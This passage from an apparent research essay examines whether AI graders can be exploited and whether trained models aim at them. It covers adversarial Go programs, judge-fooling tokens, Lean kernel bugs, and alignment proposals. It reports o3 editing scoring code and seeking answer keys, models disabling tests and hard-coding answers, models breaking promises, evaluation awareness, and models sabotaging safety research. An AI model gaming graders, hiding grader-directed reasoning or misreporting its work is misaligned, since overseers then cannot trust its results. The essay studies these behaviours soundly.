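KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training the program to beat it. In the other, they rebuilt the program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three defences. The table gives some win rates for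 the first two. The amount of search is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 positions.

| Defence | Search by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
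| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacks took much less computing power than the defences. Training the adversary that won 91% of its games took 6% as much computing power as training the program it beat. The figure was less than 5% for the adversary that won 81% and 26% for the one that won 42%.

The defences worked against the attacks they were trained on. After each of the nine rounds, the program beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, provided it searched enough. But the next adversary usually won with another version of the ring, often one that a person could hardly tell from the last. Amateurs easily learn to deal with all of these rings, yet the programs didn't learn the general idea from thousands of examples. More search made the programs harder to beat but didn't prevent exploitation. Attacking a program that searched four times as much took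 slightly more than four times the computing power.

The rules of Go determine who has won at the end of a game, and no adversary got a false win under them. The adversaries won real games by exploiting the network's learned judgement of positions. This suggests that a narrow setting protects a grader only if the grader applies exact rules, as the tic-tac-toe program does.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR.AI, cites the 2022 attack in arguing that no machine-learning system known to its authors had both solved a non-trivial problem and withstood a well-resourced attack. The paper gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve this vulnerability before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they will solve it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. "Solve" here means only that nobody could exploit the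 systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. These estimates are guesses, but they are pessimistic, as is Turner's 95% confidence that people won't train a grader that is secure against equally intelligent actors.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, including during training. Although these judges understand far more than a Go program, those of 2025 often missed obvious tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test in which judges compared answers with a reference solution. The test used no optimizer, and the answers were ten fixed responses with almost no content, which any attentive person would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted one of them up to 35% of the time, and a model built to verify answers accepted another on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics test. Retraining judges to reject such responses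 worked very well.

Those rates are out of date for the strongest current judges, but they still show that people can rely on a judge for ordinary answers without noticing a gross error that those answers never trigger.

An automated search can find such errors faster than people can. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search for short sequences of text that change a judge's verdict from "wrong" to "right". It also reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to optimize a model against the judge. An ordinary judge accepted some wrong answers, which corrupted the reward. Retraining the judge on the sequences from the search cut these false acceptances by an average of 94% across ten runs, and training did not collapse into exploiting the judge in any of them.

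This is one of the better results for defenders, and it may be enough to get a developer through a training run. But it doesn't establish that the retrained judge would withstand an agent that studied it. The defended Go programs also lost only a few per cent of their games to the adversaries they had trained against, and that figure was a poor predictor of how they would do against the next adversary.

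### Judging work that is hard to check

Those judges at least had questions with known answers. Many of the plans that people would like an advanced AI to produce, such as research plans, have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was very confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference about 77% of the time.

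The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models' results were not distinguishable from chance.

A commenter under *TASTE* thought that the test underestimated both the researchers and Fable 5. By their calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote fairly little before answering and couldn't search the web. More reasoning does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could. The human figure also measures agreement, not accuracy, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

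Opus 4.6 wasn't writing to please the judges, so this test had no optimizer. But some of the judges' errors were systematic, and an optimizer could exploit them. Baig and colleagues found that models changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite an instruction not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Training that rewarded proposals for pleasing such a judge would probably produce proposals that repeat the question in more detail. If the people checking the judge agree with each other only three times in four, it could take a long time for anyone to notice the problem.

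### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers in mathematics are the best counterexample to the claim that every grader gets exploited. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, accepts or rejects each proof, so it is in effect a grader with two scores.

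On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, too soon for anyone to have read the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The checking took little ingenuity, and one independent checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

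Checking a formal proof is easier than finding one, even if the prover is dishonest, because every step still has to pass the checker. Formal proofs are therefore an exception to Turner's claim that judging a plan is no easier than thinking of one when the planner is trying to mislead the judge. A simple grader can reliably mark proofs from a system far more capable than the people who rely on the grade. An exact specification and a small trusted core make this possible.

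#### An exact specification

Experts in number theory and Lean had carefully examined Mathlib's short, precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared. The two communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement. Without that check, a prover could have proved something easier and given it the same name.

Getting a statement right is harder than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a mistake in it:

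for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes this version of Fermat's Last Theorem false. An AI asked to prove or refute it could refute it in one line, and Lean would be right to accept the refutation, but people would learn nothing about the actual theorem.

That mistake is easy to spot, but others might not be. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says that, as of November 2026, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that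 it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no algorithm can fully solve this problem. Translating ordinary mathematical prose faithfully into Lean requires resolving its ambiguities, which they show is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve in every case. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. The theorem that Lean checked still stands, but Lean verifies only the formal text, so people have to check for themselves that this text matches what they meant.

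#### A small trusted core

Lean is a large program, but only one part of it, the *kernel*, has to be correct. The kernel checks each step of a proof against the rules of the logic and rejects any bad step, so the AI that wrote the proof, the tools it used and its reasons for choosing an approach can all be unreliable.

The kernel itself can contain errors, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, through an unrelated bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues fixed the kernel bug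 an hour after receiving a report of it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding a different kernel bug that month with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These cases are the closest to the kind of optimizer Turner and Baker had in mind. The false Collatz proof fitted the flaws of two particular checkers, so whoever or whatever constructed it was exploiting how they worked, and succeeded for a few days.

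The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also criticized designs that put so much into the kernel. De Moura replied, in effect, that the attack had needed a different bug in each of two programs, and one of the bugs had already been fixed, so independent checkers still help if people keep them up to date.

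Lean's developers then went further and proved a checker sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent with standard set theory. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel all at once, but not a bug in the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program. The developers therefore also made a version in another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

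A kernel bug violates a written rule, so someone can fix it by adding the missing line. KataGo couldn't be fixed this way because no line of its code says what a ring of stones is. Its developers could only train it on more examples of rings.

The Riemann proof on its own proves little about deliberate attacks, because there is no sign that Claude was trying to cheat. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, had heard people worry that AI agents would secretly exploit a kernel bug to avoid the work of writing a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he hadn't yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The proof about con-leche is better evidence because it covers every possible input, including those that a hostile superintelligence might choose.

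Lean and the chewing-gum whitelist are both counterexamples to Turner and Baker's original claim about graders, but only Lean can accept answers that its designers couldn't have supplied. Lean doesn't contradict Turner's revised claim, because that claim is about plans for acting in reality. It also doesn't undermine his confidence that nobody will *train* a secure grader, because a Lean kernel applies rules that people wrote down rather than rules it learned from examples.

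### Why plans are harder to check than proofs

Suppose designers wanted a checker like Lean for the diamond AI's plans. Lean's kernel has the full proof and the rules of logic, which are all it needs to determine whether the proof is valid. But a grader judging whether a plan will yield diamonds also has to predict whether the press will overheat, the graphite will be pure and the supplier will go bankrupt, so it needs a world model.

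That world model would be part of the trusted core, so if it is wrong about presses, a useless plan can get a top score. By contrast, a mistaken hunch from Claude about prime numbers leads at worst to a failed proof. Nobody knows how to make a model of the whole world small enough to inspect, and the good ones are learned, like KataGo's evaluation of positions.

The specification would also be a problem. A chemist could define a diamond exactly, as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but the designers would also have to specify when to count the diamonds, which side effects to forbid and how the definition relates to what a camera or other sensor can detect. Even the simple groups, which are already mathematical objects, needed 5,600 lines of definitions.

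One could try to get around this by writing a formal model of the relevant physics and economics, M, and requiring the AI to prove a statement of this form:

if the world behaves as M describes, then plan p yields at least a million diamonds

A Lean kernel could check the proof and would reject a false one, however clever the AI. But an AI that cared only about passing the kernel's check could still choose a plan that works in M and fails in reality. If M left out overheating, the AI could propose running one press at a thousand times its normal speed. The proof would be valid because the plan works in M, but the real press would melt.

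Even Lean is exposed to the physical world to some extent, because it runs on real computers and a Lean file can contain code that runs while the file is being processed. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, he first isolated them from the rest of his machine, because such code could in theory delete his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks of the Riemann proof on an exported copy that contained no code to execute. Their guarantee holds for an actor that can only submit a proof, and they used the exported copy to enforce that limit.

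## Do trained models aim at their graders?

A grader's flaws matter most if the model is trying to exploit them. In July 2022, a few months before the essays on grader optimization, Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such models, a view he summarized as "reward is not the optimization target". He reasoned that training strengthens the computations that led to a reward, so a model will come to pursue reward itself only if those computations were about reward.

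In one of his examples, someone goes out for pizza with friends. As with the friend's smile in shard theory, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so the person becomes keener on friends and pizza. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too and moved them closer to seeking reward for its own sake.

Turner also imagined a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, and a trainer who presses a reward button each time it does so. The robot eventually understands that it could press the button itself. But training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish, so it has a reason not to press it. The argument depends partly on timing, because an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and should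 acquire other values first.

Training does select for high reward, and Ruthenis's case for wrapper minds relies on this. Turner's answer to such arguments is that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as the diamonds in the example of the robot in the room.

Turner accepted that some agents care about reward. He thought some people do, and he expected trained agents to have a weak, secondary interest in it. He later limited his argument to certain training methods and admitted he hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That exchange prompted *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a request for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms have reward as their target.

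### Cheating on tests

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes many cases from programming and AI research tasks, mostly involving OpenAI's o3. Sometimes o3 altered the code that scored its work or looked for the answer the scorer was using, instead of solving the problem.

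o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. METR suggests this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder. The true rates may be higher, since METR's staff mostly read runs that already looked suspicious. METR had two ways of finding such runs, and when it compared them on an earlier model, each missed cheating that the other caught.

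On many tasks, o3 seemed to know that it was cheating. After it planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR also ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for MIRI, reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 80% when told not to cheat. The figure rose to 95% when METR asked for methods that the designer had probably intended. It was 70% both when METR told o3 not to reward hack and when METR asked it to avoid shortcuts because the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

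A misunderstanding of the task therefore can't explain most of the cheating. There are three other explanations:

- o3 has a habit. Training rewarded certain shortcuts, and it takes them in similar situations without any further aim.
- o3 wants to pass. It cares about completing the task, and it counts the task as complete when the task's own tests are satisfied.
- o3 wants high marks from whatever is grading it, and would abandon the task to get them.

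Only a model that wants high marks can be a grader-optimizer, and only if the marks are its main or only aim.

METR found some evidence that models cheat out of habit. On one task, models often assumed that the answers were available and tried to read them, but there were none. METR suspected that the models had learned to do this by cheating successfully in training. METR's tests did not reward the models for their scores, so their behaviour there had to come from earlier training.

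Some later behaviour is too flexible to be a fixed habit. Rogero reports that when developers close off one way of cheating, agents often look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. They had to adapt whenever a step failed. But an agent would have had a reason to do this whether it wanted to pass the tests or to get high marks.

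### Motives that look the same in training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that rival predictions about what AI systems will want have the same justification. An AI with any of the predicted motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three families of such motives:

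- *Fitness-seekers* want to influence what AI systems do once they are in use, or want something that leads closely to such influence, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that worked well in training, such as flattering the user.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the desire for reward as one case of a broader type. An AI might instead want its developers to choose it for deployment and care about scores only as a means to that. A fitness-seeker that wants reward and little else is a grader-optimizer. A schemer isn't one, because it would have no use for high scores once it had power. In 2022, Turner predicted something like a kludge of narrower aims, though he hoped those aims could be good. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* similarly distinguishes an AI that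 wants high scores from one that wants things that merely correlated with high scores in training.

As with the robot and the glass bead, researchers can distinguish these motives only in situations where they lead to different behaviour. For the three explanations of o3's cheating, such situations might be:

| Situation | A habit of shortcuts | Wanting to pass the tests | Wanting high marks |
|---|---|---|---|
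| A familiar shortcut has stopped working | Tries it anyway | Looks for another way to pass | Looks for another way to get marks |
| The marks depend on something other than the tests | Behaves as before | Behaves as before | Goes after the marks |
| There are no tests and no grader | Still takes familiar shortcuts | Has no tests to cheat on | Has no marks to gain by cheating, or by working |

A real model could have all three motives to some degree, and it could wrongly believe that someone was grading it.

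### When developers allow the cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack in the kind of training it uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interfering with monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A habit of taking shortcuts on tests doesn't explain why a model would sabotage safety research, and a wish for high marks doesn't obviously explain it either. Learning to cheat seems to have changed the models more broadly.

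Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still hack and collect the reward, but doing so no longer violates its instructions.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares models that hacked with permission, models that hacked without it, and models that never learned to hack. Those that hacked without permission became more misaligned at about the time they started hacking. Those that never learned to hack showed no such increase, and those that hacked with permission scored about the same as the models that never hacked.

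These results support Turner's account of what reward does. Rewarding the same kind of behaviour had very different effects depending on whether the model had permission. We would expect this if reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action, because "I'm doing what they asked" and "I'm getting away with it" are different thoughts. But the experiments measured misbehaviour, not the desire for high marks, so a model that hacked with permission might still have learned to want high marks.

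The permission also seems to work only in certain forms. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a model first trained on invented documents in which reward hacking was compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The model expressed this belief even when questioners argued against it, but the belief didn't protect it from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack. According to Rogero, researchers don't understand well why inoculation prompting works, and they have found gaps in its protection.

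### Models that think about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought* that researchers can read. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing for OpenAI, studied o3's chains of thought at different stages of reinforcement learning, before it had any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the given scenario. For example, o3 might reason about whether hidden tests will run on its code after submission.

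Metagaming became more common during o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment. o3 also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was there. The share of alignment tests in which it remarked that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

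One experiment suggests that these remarks were more than a verbal habit. When the researchers told o3 that a high score on a test would prevent its deployment, its reasoning about being evaluated increased greatly over training. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent deployment. o3 seems to have thought about the evaluation mainly when it had a reason to underperform.

Thinking about a grader is different from wanting its approval. In several tests, o3's rate of bad actions stayed about as high as before while metagaming increased. A comment on the post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* suggests this may be because the model often finds a way to interpret the bad action as what its developers really wanted. o3 also showed no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests from Anthropic's study, and it seldom succeeded at reward hacking during this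 part of its training.

Later safety training had mixed effects on o3. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether o3 stopped thinking about graders on the first test or only stopped writing those thoughts down.

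Anthropic has evidence that models can think about graders without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes findings from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, without any mention of grading in the prompt or in the model's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping Fable 5 to score well, but the result doesn't show why the model used it, since a model with other goals could also score better by using what it knows about its grader.

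A chain of thought that mentions reward is ambiguous too. Turner lists several things a model might mean when it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, distinguished aiming for high marks from aiming to do what developers intend by changing models' beliefs about what graders reward. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded code with double quotation marks, while the company's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Neither set described how AI models respond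 to these preferences.

Let R be the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks. The measure of grader-following is

gap = logit R(grader prefers double, leadership single) − logit R(grader prefers single, leadership double)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is important because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and adopt the style to please them.

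To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an OpenAI model to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please the leadership. The method usually identified which of the three a version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of o3 (copies saved at different stages of training), again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training progressed, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

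Another experiment concerned honesty. The model could finish a programming task only by using a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
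|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

The 9% is more informative than the 87%. A habit of cheating or a desire to pass the tests could explain the 87%, because the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Neither explains why it usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also seen documents in which OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The documents probably drew attention to honesty in both conditions, but that can't explain the difference between them. A second test, about falsifying records, gave a similar result.

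Training that rewards hacking seems to have the same effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When choosing between two coding styles, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the models had apparently learned something more general about pleasing graders.

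This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model aim at its grader. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed more about the model than the beliefs they were meant to change. The method also can't show whether a model wants high marks for their own sake or is a schemer that wants them as protection. And it compares the grader's influence with that of only a few other authorities, so it doesn't establish that high marks are the model's main aim.

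### When there is no grader

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist argues against the idea that current models seek reward everywhere. A model that aimed only for high marks would have little reason to do good work in an ordinary conversation. METR had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Yet nostalgebraist used Sol almost every day, often to discuss software design, and had never clearly seen it cheat. A model that always looked for a grader would have wasted time in these discussions searching for an answer key that didn't exist.

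The essay distinguishes *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward-pursuit*. Claude Fable 5's writing has mannerisms that probably pleased a judge in training. If a user objects to them, Fable can explain exactly why they don't work on that user, but it keeps using them. A model that was trying to please the user, or a judge representing the user, would adapt. According to nostalgebraist, most of the bad behaviour that people meet in everyday use is reflexive, and models pursue reward flexibly mainly in situations that look like graded tests.

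One of the metagaming researchers replied that models fairly regularly reward hack in ordinary coding work too. nostalgebraist found this plausible and consistent with the essay, since some ordinary work resembles a graded test. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organization Transluce, which classed nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined as severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight.

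Another commenter thought the important difference might be supervision. They had told a model to keep working until several hundred tests passed, and returned hours later to find that it had disabled some tests and hard-coded the answers to others. The same models behaved well when the commenter checked on them often. Graded training tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, so everyday experience can't separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by keeping task length and supervision fixed and changing only the signs that someone will grade the result.

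### How Turner's prediction has held up

In 2025, Turner returned to his 2022 prediction, which was about models that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that almost all the reward hacking observed so far is instead *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

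He also withdrew his argument about timing. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. This was one reason he considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022. Another was that models learn from this text that clever AI systems seek reward, and may come to behave that way. But he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

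To count against this prediction, a model would have to choose getting more reward over completing the task when it can't do both, more than 70% of the time and in a variety of situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it. The o3 checkpoints don't meet this standard, because they did what they believed the grader would reward and left the grader alone. But Turner insisted in 2022 that a grader-optimizer doesn't have to tamper with its grader, so his forecast could come true even if training often produced grader-optimizers.

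Nobody has yet shown that a trained model's main or only aim is high marks, and the usefulness of current models in ungraded work suggests that deployed models don't have that aim. To that extent, the evidence supports Turner. But it counts against the stronger expectation that a desire for high marks would stay weak unless developers instilled it on purpose, because reinforcement learning aimed only at ability apparently strengthened that desire in o3. Deployed models have also had other training, so their good behaviour doesn't show what reinforcement learning alone would produce.

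The findings best fit a desire for high marks that is strong in some situations and weak in others, which Turner would call a shard. When this desire is active, the model has the same reason as a grader-optimizer to look for its grader's mistakes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task.

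## What the argument means for designers

Designers can't fully control which goals a model learns, but they have to decide which goals to aim for. Turner advises giving up every scheme meant to produce an agent whose goal is a high output from a grader. This rules out several well-known alignment proposals, though only one version of some of them.

### Designs that make a grade the goal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an *approval-directed agent*, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The grader is Hugh's considered judgement, and Arthur is motivated to get a high rating from it.

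Arthur has little reason to tamper with Hugh. Suppose action X would put Hugh in a generous mood and add 0.2 to all his ratings, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Arthur picks Y, because Hugh's mood would raise both ratings equally. The one odd exception is that if Arthur predicts he will seize control of the ratings and give that very action full marks, the prediction could be self-fulfilling.

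Turner worries about actions that mislead Hugh while he considers them. Turner thinks the problem becomes serious if an action can be three paragraphs of English. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰⁰ possible 300-word texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but a smart agent could search for the ones that manipulate their reader.

In *amplification*, a person works with several copies of an AI, and together they form a more capable overseer. Designers use this overseer to train a better model, give the person copies of that model, and repeat the process. In one version, the model learns to imitate the overseer without being graded. In the approval-based version, it learns to act in ways that the overseer rates highly. Turner objects only if designers want the trained model to care about those ratings for their own sake.

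*Indirect normativity* is for designers who can't write down the right values but can describe a process for finding them, such as coherent extrapolated volition. An AI could rank its plans by what a simulated civilization would say about them after completing that process. The simulated civilization is then the grader, and the AI's goal is to get a favourable verdict from it.

Turner also includes schemes that use a *reporter*, a model trained to reveal what another AI knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. A truthful reporter would be very useful, but an AI whose goal is for the reporter to report that the diamond is there has a reason to look for situations where the reporter is wrong.

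He exempts one form of indirect normativity, in which the AI would work out which program a group of altruistic, superintelligent designers would recommend, run it, and shut itself off. The imagined designers only tell the AI what to do, and it isn't trying to earn a mark from them. He doesn't expect anyone to build this in time to be useful.

### A judge that accepts one program

Wei Dai replied that a grader could reproduce the exempted design exactly. Let X be the program that the altruistic designers would recommend. The simulated civilization could work out X for itself and then grade every plan by comparing text:

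Grader(p) = 1 if p is "run X, then shut down without doing anything else", and 0 otherwise

No plan can exploit a grader that just compares text, so an AI that wants the top grade would run X and shut down, as in the design that Turner considers safer.

Turner agreed that this works if the judges can just compare text, but he had two doubts. The judges have no memory of other gradings, so each time they have to work out what they are being asked to do, and a plan might attack them through the computer that stores it before they decide how to check it. The text also might not determine what the plan would do. A plan that appears to run X might run a dangerous program, Y, if the AI reads it in a different programming language. Turner thought the judges would probably have to understand the AI's internal state to rule this out, so he tentatively stood by his view.

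Dai's judge uses a whitelist, like the grader that accepts only one way of chewing gum, but the simulated civilization decides what is on the list. Dai's example shows that an agent seeking a top grade could in principle do something good that its human designers couldn't have specified. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim about what people currently know how to build, because nobody knows how to build the simulated civilization.

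### A grader that sees the reasoning

Rohin Shah's defence of graders is more practical. He would use a robust grader to oversee training, without aiming to give the model particular motives. He doesn't recommend setting out to build a grader-optimizer, but he thinks an agent that aims for this grader's marks would be acceptable if training happened to produce one, because the agent can't trick a sufficiently competent grader.

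He thought Turner was picturing a grader that looks only at finished plans. Suppose an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An overseer who receives only this plan sees a long string of letters and can't tell whether the result would clean the water or start an epidemic. *Informed oversight* is the problem of giving the overseer the agent's relevant knowledge, which in this case includes what the sequence is for.

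A values-executor seems to have an advantage here, because the part that judges the plan can use the same knowledge as the part that devised it. Shah replied that a competent grader would also have access to the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps to the model's full training history. He agreed that designers no longer need informed oversight once they have a working values-executor. But they need it to build one, since otherwise they may reward the wrong thing and instil the wrong value.

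The pond plan would be much easier to judge if the overseer could see the agent's genuine reasoning. But if the overseer scores both the plan and a written explanation, a grader-optimizer has a reason to choose whichever explanation makes the plan look best. The overseer therefore needs a record of the agent's thinking that the agent can't tailor to the overseer. Written chains of thought don't fully provide this, since Anthropic detected internal awareness of a grader in a model whose written reasoning never mentioned one.

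### A grader that the agent can't outgrow

A grader that is secure today might fail once the agent is more intelligent. A values-executor seems less exposed to this problem, because nobody has to grade its new plans after training. But Shah doubted that it would be safe to let such an agent grow without further care. He compared it to giving people the ability to edit their own brains, which he thought several would use to destroy themselves. To avoid this, an agent has to reflect on its values as it learns more and reject changes that might damage them.

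Shah argued that a competent grader could impose the same caution. Such a grader would reject any plan that made the AI far more intelligent without also making the grader more capable. It would rate highly plans to improve the grader's wisdom or to solve the alignment problem before building a successor. He expected either design to learn this caution from people and existing knowledge, so he saw no advantage for values-executors.

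The grader has to recognize which plans would let the agent become too capable for it to evaluate. For example, a plan to buy computers for controlling diamond presses might also give the agent the means to improve itself. A grader-optimizer would have no reason to mention this unless doing so raised its score.

Charles Foster raised a similar objection. He argued that even if designers could read an agent's reasons perfectly and block every plan that scored well by trickery, their safety would depend on a restraint that the agent doesn't want to preserve. They would have to keep the restraint working for as long as they used the agent. He asked why designers with that ability wouldn't instead use it to make the agent want the right things.

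#### When designers don't know what they want

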